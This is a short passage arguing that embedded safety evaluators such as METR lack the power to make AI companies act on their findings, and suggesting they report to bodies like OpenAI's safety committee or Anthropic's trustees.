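Embedded evaluators can give a board reliable facts and the expertise to understand them, but they can't make the company act on either. They don't decide whether to release a model, how much risk is acceptable or who runs the company. A government examiner inside a bank works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, but a nonprofit such as METR isn't backed by a regulator with that power.

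Evaluators would therefore be more useful if they reported to a body with the power to act on their findings. OpenAI's committee could read the full results before deciding whether to halt a release, and Anthropic's trustees could use them to judge whether the directors were doing their job. Both bodies already handle confidential information, so the companies would have little reason to withhold the results.
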